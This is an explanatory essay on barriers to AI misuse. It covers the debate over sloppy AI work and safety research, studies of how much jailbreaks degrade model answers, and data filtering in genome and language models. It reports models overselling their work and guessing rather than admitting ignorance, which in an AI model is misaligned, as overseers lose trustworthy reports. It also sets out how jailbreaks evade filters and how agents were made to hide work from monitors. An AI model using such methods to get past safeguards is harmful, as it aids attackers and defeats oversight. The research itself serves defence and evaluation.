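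*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that these failures can come from training. Developers reward answers that look right, so a model that guesses does better than one that admits it doesn't know. The model may be able to do the job, or at least to recognise that it hasn't done it, and still not use that ability. The essay notes that a drone that can't aim is much safer than one that aims well at the wrong people, although both are failures.

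How much protection the failure gives depends on its cause. If the model lacks the ability, nobody can use it until somebody trains a better model. But if the model has the ability and training has taught it to cut corners, a skilled user can recover some of the lost work with better instructions and a reviewer, as the Redwood researcher did, and so could a criminal.

### Demski's case for the repair

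Demski worried about this kind of sloppy work well before those models came out. People often call it slop, meaning AI output that looks fine at first glance but turns out to be wrong. In this dispute, the danger comes from a laboratory rather than a criminal. The laboratory might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without knowing how to control it.

Demski starts from a scenario in an argument by John Wentworth. In it, a laboratory builds AI that can speed up research and asks it how to make superintelligence safe. The AI produces slop, an answer that is plausible but wrong. The laboratory can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so it believes the problem is solved and goes ahead. No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen, and Demski finds it plausible that slop is a likelier route to catastrophe than plotting.

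If so, Demski reasons, safety researchers should want AI to do better work, even though this also speeds up AI development. Demski thinks a model should apply what it knows wherever it matters, correct mistakes instead of rationalising them, know the limits of its knowledge, and bring its understanding of morality to tasks that don't mention morality. Demski suggests looking for methods in logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to claims not yet proved.

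Part of the evidence was Demski's own experience of asking models for new mathematical proofs. The models produced arguments that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. Errors in newer models' proofs took longer to find, which made those models worse than useless for this work.

Demski illustrates the trade-off with a story about someone who discovers a method for getting a model to use its knowledge consistently. If the discoverer keeps it secret to avoid speeding up AI, two years later a new model persuades everyone to adopt bad safety measures, and humanity eventually dies out. If the discoverer publishes it, AI advances faster, but the new model assesses safety proposals honestly and good arguments win more often. Demski admits that the method is unrealistically good. The story also assumes that laboratories would listen to a model that told them to stop. Demski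 accepts that if they wouldn't, sharing almost any useful idea with them would be a mistake.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes doubts that slop is a separate problem from weakness. An AI that produces slop doesn't work very well, so it should be as bad at improving itself as at making itself safe. On this view, asking for less slop amounts to asking for more powerful AI and hoping that it solves the safety problem before it causes a disaster.

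Demski answers that the two kinds of work get different feedback. A laboratory can quickly test whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, and discard changes that don't, but can't quickly test whether a safety measure will hold for a much stronger system years later. An AI can therefore generate many bad ideas for improving itself and still make progress, while its bad ideas about safety go undetected. Demski compares the limit of the AI's abilities to a cliff edge. People see it do well wherever they can check, assume it does equally well where they can't, and don't realise when they have gone over the edge.

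They also disagreed about how much a repair would help safety research compared with how much danger it would add. Another commenter, defending what they took to be Demski's view, suggested that a repair might bring forward the abilities that help safety research by three days and dangerous abilities by one. Byrnes thought the ratio was one to one. In Byrnes's view, the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous is the ability to form correct and coherent understandings of complex subjects, and removing slop would more or less provide that ability.

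To see why the ratio matters, suppose a repair brings helpful abilities forward by s days and dangerous ones by d days. The time researchers have with helpful AI before dangerous AI arrives grows by

s − d

At a ratio of three to one, they gain two days for each day of added speed. At one to one, they gain nothing, and everyone preparing without AI, including lawmakers, loses a day. The repair is then harmful, unless it has some benefit not counted here.

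Demski thinks it is too simple to rank research by how much it favours safety over capability, because a laboratory with better AI may also make fewer mistakes along the way. Demski compares this to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who keeps running around near cliffs. The shoes would make the teenager faster, but would also improve their reaction time, awareness of obstacles and even wisdom. The teenager might then reach a cliff sooner, or might stop just before the edge. Demski calls it a tough call, but would hand over the shoes if the aim is for the teenager to grow up, and withhold them if the aim is only to delay the fall.

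The analogy describes the choice fairly but assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is how much wisdom the shoes provide for each bit of speed. The teenager may also get the same shoes elsewhere. Byrnes argues that superintelligence requires AI that makes better judgements, so companies will make the repair sooner or later whatever safety researchers do. Making it early gains nothing unless something else would delay dangerous AI. A shortage of computing power could do that, but Byrnes thinks there is already more than enough. Safety researchers might as well work on other things until companies make the repair.

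One commenter proposed a compromise: develop such methods in secret and share them with laboratories shortly before they were needed. Demski thought this was doomed because training would only become more expensive and outsiders would find it increasingly hard to influence how companies build their models.

### The evidence by late 2026

Companies did much of the repair themselves. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks where a program can verify the result. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast, though this was a pilot of a new method on a single task. Models have also improved quickly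 at mathematics, because developers can train them on problems whose solutions a program can check. Demski's complaint about proofs no longer describes the best models' ability. This progress supports Byrnes's point that safety researchers did not need to help.

Progress on judgement has been slower, which supports Demski. The same generation of models that speeds up programming couldn't design a test that METR's staff wanted to use. In June, METR (2026) had found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

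These results also bear on whether slop is just a lack of capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI had possibly doubled the pace. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is even roughly right, models can greatly help build stronger AI while still doing poor work on questions without clear answers, and Byrnes's argument that a sloppy AI would be equally bad at both looks wrong for the models of 2026.

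Byrnes could reply that these models aren't yet the dangerous kind. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and in June it had judged Mythos 5 likely unable to do so reliably on projects lasting several weeks. Better judgement may be what they lack, and if so, supplying it would remove one of the last barriers. The evidence fits that view too, since it shows that AI can speed up its own development without good judgement, but not how far this can go.

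Nobody has measured how much these repairs would help safety research relative to the development of new abilities. Redwood Research gives the most useful estimate, which varies by failure. Models' habit of overselling their work probably hurts safety research only modestly more than it hurts the development of new abilities, so the ratio for fixing it would be closer to Byrnes's one to one. The gap is much larger for models' failure to make a real effort on conceptual questions. Redwood also expects the gap for overselling to widen as companies fix the problems that drive customers away.

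How companies fix these problems matters as well. Redwood considers four possibilities:

| How companies improve the work | Likely effect on safety research that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Better training data for AI development tasks that are easy to check | Little improvement |
| Focusing AI development on simple measures of success | No improvement |
| Better ways to supervise AI on tasks where people mostly agree on the answer | Helps with some of it |
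| Training that makes good habits carry over to other tasks | Mostly or fully solves the problem, if the AI isn't secretly working against its developers |

Only the last would achieve most of what Demski wants without help from safety researchers. Redwood estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour it had seen would be much rarer on comparable tasks within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But it thought similar problems were very likely to persist on questions where experts often disagree.

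Redwood therefore recommends that safety researchers work only on the cases that are hardest to check, such as conceptual research, and leave ordinary programming to the companies. This is narrower than Demski's proposal and avoids much of Byrnes's objection, because it concentrates on work that customers aren't already paying companies to improve. It still carries risk, since a model that got better at conceptual research would help anyone with a use for it. Redwood also suggests pressing companies to shift effort from adding abilities to reducing sloppy work. That would redirect the companies' existing effort, whereas a new method from outside would add to it.

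## The lower quality of answers from jailbroken models

When someone gets past a model's refusals, the jailbroken model often leaves out details or reasons badly. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. It is better targeted at misuse than the other natural barriers discussed so far. Hallucinations hurt honest programmers as well as hackers, but the jailbreak tax doesn't affect a student who asks a chemistry question in the ordinary way. If safety researchers could choose one failure to leave unfixed, this would be a good candidate.

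### Why Anthropic found the loss reassuring

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The most worrying jailbreaks are therefore those that work on almost any question in the field and keep the answers accurate. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in five to ten. It counted the likely drop in answer quality on those days as "a further reduction in risk". This argument is similar to the inability argument but weaker, since it claims only that a jailbroken model can't do the harmful thing well.

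Part of the evidence came from a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight. Graders gave points for specific details. Successful jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 over the eight questions, about 31% below the 7.0 scored by a version of the model without refusals. But contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, and on six of the eight questions their average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The scores may therefore reflect when people stopped trying more than how much the jailbreaks could have produced.

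A small trial gave better evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both others. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems.

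This jailbreak provided no measurable uplift. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result. Anthropic still wrote in its February 2026 risk report that most jailbreaks it had found seemed to weaken the model, sometimes substantially, though it based this on "limited testing".

### Measuring the loss on harmless questions

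The quality of a jailbroken answer is hard to measure. Judging instructions for a bomb takes expertise, and a grader also needs to know how well the same model would have answered without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse either mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and compared the answers with those of the original model.

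They defined the tax as a relative loss:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. The middle-sized Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut its accuracy by about 91%, to roughly 8%. The largest relative loss in the study was 92%.

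For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They reworded maths problems to be about subjects like bombs or drug trafficking. To check that odd wording wasn't causing errors, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects like unicorns and magic potions. The jailbroken model's accuracy on the dangerous subjects was up to 26% lower than its normal accuracy on the harmless ones.

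One problem was to work out how much more one worker would earn than another, with wages paid in cargo. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms when the cargo was harmless. When the cargo was drugs, it refused. After a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation but the wrong answer, 7 kilograms, because it had applied some pay rises to the wrong shipments. Someone who couldn't solve the problem themselves would have had no obvious reason to doubt the answer.

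The 92% figure is a worst case. Some jailbreaks barely reduce accuracy, which shows that refusal training left the models' abilities intact. Nikolić and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between how often a jailbreak got past refusals and how well it preserved accuracy. Harder maths problems didn't clearly increase the loss of accuracy, and larger models didn't reduce it. In 2025, then, it was reasonable to think that the loss would persist as models improved, though an attacker could avoid most of it by choosing a good jailbreak.

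### The loss in stronger models

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that jailbreaking lowered the quality of answers much less in better models. The four researchers, who all work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had been paid or invited to attack the company's safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also experiment.

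They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous biology. These are the average results for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting:

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, normal → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science reasoning | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
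| Hazardous biology knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

The average relative loss fell from 33.1% to 7.7%, and the average absolute loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On the cloning questions, the stronger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy but more percentage points, about 24 compared with 18, because its original accuracy was higher.

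An attacker cares less about either loss than about the accuracy that remains. Across the five sets, jailbroken Haiku averaged 41% and jailbroken Opus 76%. Of that rise of nearly 36 points, about 22 came from Opus's higher normal accuracy and about 13 from its smaller loss. If Opus had still lost a third of its accuracy, it would have scored about 56% when jailbroken, which is below Haiku's normal score of 61%. Jailbroken Opus actually beat the normal score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on every set of questions. Zhu and colleagues note that a jailbreak typically left a model about as accurate as one a step or two less capable, so by this measure the tax delays an attacker only until the next model or two comes out.

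Multiple-choice scores understate the loss, because a model could get about 25% of the four-option hazardous biology questions right by guessing. If we count only accuracy above that level, Haiku's loss rises from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 2% to 3%, so guessing doesn't explain the gap between the models.

Averages across all 28 jailbreaks also understate what a well-informed attacker could do. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current filters, so their effect on accuracy matters little. The share of a model's ability that reaches an attacker is roughly

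share of requests that get past the filters × (1 − jailbreak tax)

Some elaborate jailbreaks got past the filters 52% to 92% of the time but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third, so an attacker would get roughly 35% to 61% of the model's ability. The strongest jailbreak got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than 5%, so an attacker would get at least 87%. These figures are rough because the researchers measured evasion on 25 harmful questions and accuracy on harmless ones.

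Zhu and colleagues tested the strongest jailbreak technique and found that versions which evaded the filter more thoroughly did not reduce the model's accuracy any further. This gives defenders less reason to hope that better filters would force attackers to use jailbreaks that damage its answers more.

### How well the two studies fit together

The 92% tax and the 7.7% tax reported a year later can't be used to measure a change over time, because the first is for the worst jailbreak on one set of maths problems and the second is an average over many jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions.

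The studies' results seem to conflict on whether more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. One likely reason is that the studies tested models of different ability. The largest Llama model in the earlier study normally answered 82.8% of its hazardous biology questions correctly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later one, answered 82.2% of a similar set. The loss may start to shrink only above that level. The choice of jailbreaks probably matters too. If a jailbreak drops a detail from the question, even the most capable model can't recover it, and Nikolić and colleagues took precautions against this.

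No one seems to have published a replication of the later study using another developer's models. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold elsewhere and ask others to check. Their result is awkward for their employer, which had been counting on jailbroken models to give worse answers, so it is somewhat more credible than a company's good news about its own safeguards.

### A repair that nobody set out to make

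Anthropic had no reason to want better answers from jailbroken models, but general progress produced them. Jailbreaks often make a request harder to understand, and stronger models are better at understanding difficult input. In transcripts from three models, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's success at working out what the question said strongly predicted whether it answered correctly (a correlation of 0.79). Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more.

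Honest users want the same ability, which a model needs to understand a badly scanned letter, a long contract or a bug report written in the author's third language. A developer couldn't keep the jailbreak tax high without making the model worse at this kind of work, so withholding the repair would also deny honest users a better model.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking can also shrink without a new model. At its normal setting, Opus 4.6 lost an average of about 11% of its accuracy across the five sets of questions. At the highest thinking setting, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers, it lost 7.7%. Attackers can use this setting just as customers do for hard problems.

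A developer could try to restore the drop in answer quality on purpose by training a model to give bad answers whenever it detects a jailbreak. But a model that can detect a jailbreak could refuse instead. Bad answers might waste more of an attacker's time than a refusal would, but they would also mislead any honest user whose question the model mistook for a jailbreak, and that user would have no way of knowing.

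### Questions that need reasoning and tasks that take many steps

The remaining loss of accuracy depends on the task. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the difficult science questions and 12.0% on the hazardous biology questions. The science questions depend heavily on reasoning, since letting the models think before answering raised their normal scores by about 25 points. On the biology questions, it raised them by only one point, which suggests that those answers depended mostly on what the models already knew. It is plausible that jailbreaks reduce accuracy more when questions need more reasoning, but this is far from certain, because there were only five sets of questions and they also differed in length and subject.

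If jailbreaks interfere with reasoning, they should do more damage on long tasks, where small errors add up. Zhu and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on an agent that carried out open-ended biology research and ran on a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests. Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6% on 30 tasks. The jailbreaks cut that score by 40% on average, to about 35%, with reductions ranging from under 2% to 76% depending on the jailbreak. On single questions, the same model lost only 8% to 15%.

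The researchers call this result preliminary, and the true loss of performance could be larger or smaller than they measured. The agents followed the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time, and full compliance might have lowered their performance more. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, and one designed for agents would probably lower performance less. The strongest jailbreak did much worse with agents than on single questions, apparently because of a flaw in the adaptation that an attacker could fix.

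The test also shows that the remaining protection depends partly on another safeguard, monitoring. When the researchers applied the jailbreaks without adapting them, the agent worked openly after reading its first instruction. A monitor would notice that, so the researchers made the agent try to hide its work throughout the task. They measured the 40% loss with the agent doing this. Where nobody is monitoring, an attacker has no need to hide the work and may avoid much of the loss. People who download an open model don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals out of it, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

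How reassuring this is depends on what kind of help an attacker needs. Anthropic argues that someone relying on poor or short-lived jailbreaks would struggle to get useful guidance throughout a months-long project, though it admits it is somewhat unsure whether a single session could be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems. If so, the drop in answer quality would protect least when the attacker is missing a fact. On the hazardous biology questions, the strongest model lost only about 2%.

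### What has to replace the tax

Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for the most capable models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. Developers should instead assume that a jailbroken model keeps its abilities unless tests of that particular model, jailbreak and task show otherwise. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 gives a jailbreak a lower capability score if it produces many useless results that only an expert could sort out. The score also depends on how the results compare with the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak that let a model find a famous software flaw before anyone knew about it would rate as severe, but one that let a model find the same flaw today would rate 0.

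Safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses filters, refusal training and limits on access, and it monitors for misuse afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes improved filters that evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes a harmful answer harder to disguise. Some of the filters use the model's internal activity instead of its words. To save computation, the system runs its most demanding checks only on exchanges that a simpler check has flagged.

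Unlike the tax, these protections affect honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Britain's AI Security Institute still developed a jailbreak for single conversations with the model within hours and extended it to agents within days, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). CNAS doesn't report how well the jailbroken agents worked, but the speed suggests that longer tasks will only briefly hold back skilled attackers.

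Safeguards also fail when nobody switches them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from one group of conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz adds that roughly 50,000 people took part, and that the filters skipped the conversations because they were labeled internal.

Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest protection. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. If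 the loss of quality from jailbreaking has shrunk in those models as it has in Claude, an attacker who pays the lower price will get answers nearly as good as the model can give.

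## Skills that developers left out on purpose

A jailbreak can only unlock abilities that a model already has, so some developers have tried to build models that lack a dangerous skill. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. Anthropic tried to make one of its public Claude models worse at hacking.

### A genome model without human viruses

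Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model learns to predict text. Researchers can use the patterns it learns to estimate, for example, whether a change in a human gene is likely to cause disease. The Arc Institute built it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, and released it in February 2025. Its training data contained about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every main branch of life.

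Anyone can download Evo 2, its code and its training data. Arc Institute can't add filters to a copy on someone else's machine or close that person's account, as a company that runs a model on its own computers can, so it had to act before the release. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* explains that the developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They didn't want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

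They then ran three checks to see whether the model was weak in this area. One measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would score 4, and a model that always predicted the correct next letter with complete certainty would score 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. Another check compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, and found no correlation. In the third, they tried to get the model to produce such proteins, and the results were essentially random.

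This is good evidence about the model Arc released, but much weaker evidence about what somebody could turn it into. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, repeated the results of the checks and added that future models would need more safety work. By then, people had downloaded versions of the model more than 100,000 times from one website alone.

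### How well the gap held

Within a year, two groups tested whether further training would restore what Arc had left out. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that it did so only partly. Further training lowered the model's median perplexity on viruses new to it from 3.83, barely better than guessing, to 3.55. A version trained further on harmless viruses scored 3.73, and the difference between those two versions could have been due to chance. They also had to shorten the stretches of DNA that the model could read, which may have made every version worse.

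Black and colleagues then tried a prediction task that bears on misuse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model did no better than chance. The retrained one scored 0.59, which gave no uplift over an existing specialised tool that scored 0.8. They point out that a single retrained model might still help with many other tasks. They also argue that average scores can mislead, because someone planning harm can tolerate more failures than someone making a vaccine, so a model that is only occasionally right could still be dangerous.

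Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, got more worrying results. For viruses closely related to those in the new training data, the gap closed in less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip. For more distant relatives, it shrank only a little or not at all, even after much more training. The correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to the result for a protein model that had been trained on viruses from the start. Both correlations are weak, so neither model predicted these effects well. Wei and colleagues also found signs that the unmodified Evo 2 already contained relevant information that didn't show up in its ordinary predictions. Arc's checks may therefore have missed some of what the model had learned.

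Nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been if Arc had included viruses in its training data, so neither group could tell how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models in five sizes, both with and without viral proteins. The team included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute.

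The filtering was selective. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For all other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filtered models gained 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins and 99% on other proteins. But about three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

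The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Restoring the largest model's performance took $47 to $79 of computing, not counting the cost of finding suitable data, which Maiwald and colleagues think is small for proteins because most of the data is public. The computing cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while the larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion. They conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data may also be necessary.

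These studies all measured how well models predict things about viruses, not how much a model would help someone cause an outbreak. Maiwald and colleagues say that no test yet connects the two.

### Filtering what a language model reads

A language model's training data is harder to filter, because dangerous facts are scattered through ordinary text. To test whether it could be done, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms linked to hazardous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

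Most models are trained on far too much text for people to review, so a filter like this will remove plenty of harmless material. In another version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the final stage and confirmed 4.96% of all documents as a concern, so nearly half of what the word search had flagged was probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

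O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. They had to discard many because a model could get 46% of the full set right by always choosing the longest answer. When they hid the options and scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They also tested school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the dangerous material. The tests therefore don't measure how much worse the model became for a virologist or a doctor.

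The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One lost its effect even when the researchers trained the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

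Filtering is more than ten times as durable as the alternatives, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. Almost anyone who has the data and knows how to train a model could afford that, so the main remaining obstacles are collecting the data and learning how to train a model.

Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well on questions they would otherwise have got wrong when they were given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood every attack in the study. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can look up the facts with a search tool, a person could usually do so too, which limits how much the model adds. This is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a capable model that can read ten papers and explain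 how they apply to the user's problem.

Researchers tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would work better than filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It didn't clearly do so, and some models scored higher on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps such a model on its own computers could store the knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can open. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which training confines the knowledge to one part of the model. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for vetted users.

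### What virologists lose

Arc's exclusions left Evo 2 able to do some useful virology. The model had learned from viruses that infect bacteria, so researchers could use it to design new ones, and 16 of 285 designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security see good reasons to continue this research but ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough.

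People who study human viruses lose much more. In *ViroGym*, Zhou, Golob and colleagues (2026) collected 79 sets of laboratory measurements, covering more than 550,000 altered viral proteins, to test how well models predict the effects of mutations. They want such predictions to help choose vaccine targets. Arc checked that Evo 2 lacked this ability. Black and colleagues, who support stronger safeguards, acknowledge that limiting it could slow vaccine design during an epidemic.

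Virologists have other options, such as *LucaVirus*, a model built for viruses, and this reduces both the harm and the benefit of the exclusion. The LucaVirus paper, *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, says that technical and biosafety problems had held back the use of models like Evo in virology. An honest laboratory could also retrain a filtered model for the same small sum as an attacker. The exclusion may therefore do the most harm to researchers who can't retrain a model themselves and have no colleague who can.

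Other developers have weighed the same risk and decided differently. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model for studying viral genomes, judges the danger low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the model's training data infect humans. The paper also lists several developers who chose restrictions, including those of AlphaFold 3, whose website blocks predictions for certain viral proteins.

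### Hacking skill in Anthropic's public models

Hacking is harder to leave out, because no particular set of documents contains the skill. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

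The following week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. It said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It also added filters that block risky requests, and invited security professionals to apply for fewer restrictions through a Cyber Verification Program.

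The announcement doesn't give any figures for how much the training reduced hacking skill. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the difference isn't evidence that the training worked. It's also unclear whether the training made the model worse for other users. Opus 4.7 was notably better than its predecessor at difficult programming, so any damage was smaller than the other improvements, but it might have been better still without the training. To find out, developers could compare two versions of one model that differ only in this respect, as Maiwald and colleagues did with proteins.

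Anthropic relied on controlling requests, rather than leaving skills out, when it released Claude Fable 5 and its less guarded version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The headline is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 does have hacking skills, though the public isn't supposed to be able to use them.

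Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models.

### Can a model repair code without learning to attack it?

Kate Moussouris, a security specialist, objected that the researchers' requests had worked because they were defensive. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Moussouris argues that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, explain why it matters and test the repair, and that developers can't remove this ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees and adds that security flaws are the most important bugs for a model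 to fix.

A strong objection to reducing a model's skill at exploiting software flaws is that someone who repairs a flaw has to understand what could go wrong, and a good test of the repair shows whether the attack still succeeds. Knowledge of viruses is easier to separate, because a model can learn about human genes or bacteria without learning much about the viruses that infect people. Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins with almost no effect on the rest of what the model learned. Nobody has shown that knowledge of software flaws can be separated in this way.

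The objection is weaker for other parts of an attack. An attacker who has broken into a network also has to move around it unnoticed and choose what to steal, and most programmers never need help with that. A developer might be able to reduce a model's ability to do these things with less harm to ordinary programmers. But security firms hired to imitate attackers would still lose out, and they are among the users Anthropic most wants to help.

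Moussouris's argument also points to a problem with filters. If the same request can serve defence or attack, a filter has to infer the user's purpose from the wording, and an attacker can word the request to look defensive. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 did this when it posed as a security firm. Knowing who is asking would help more, which is the main argument for vetting users.

### Vetting the users

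OpenAI also vets users, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that it describes as based on identity and trust. Approved defenders get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, while everyone else keeps the standard restrictions. OpenAI also made a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes as the most permissive in the range. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it. The Decoder reports that it performed roughly as well as Anthropic's Mythos in tests of cyberattacks.

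These programmes can do a lot of good for their participants. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software problems, more than a quarter of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). These totals don't show how many the partners had fixed. Still, if Anthropic had kept the model to itself, defenders would have had to find the flaws by other means, in a year when attackers began using agents that could break in without human direction.

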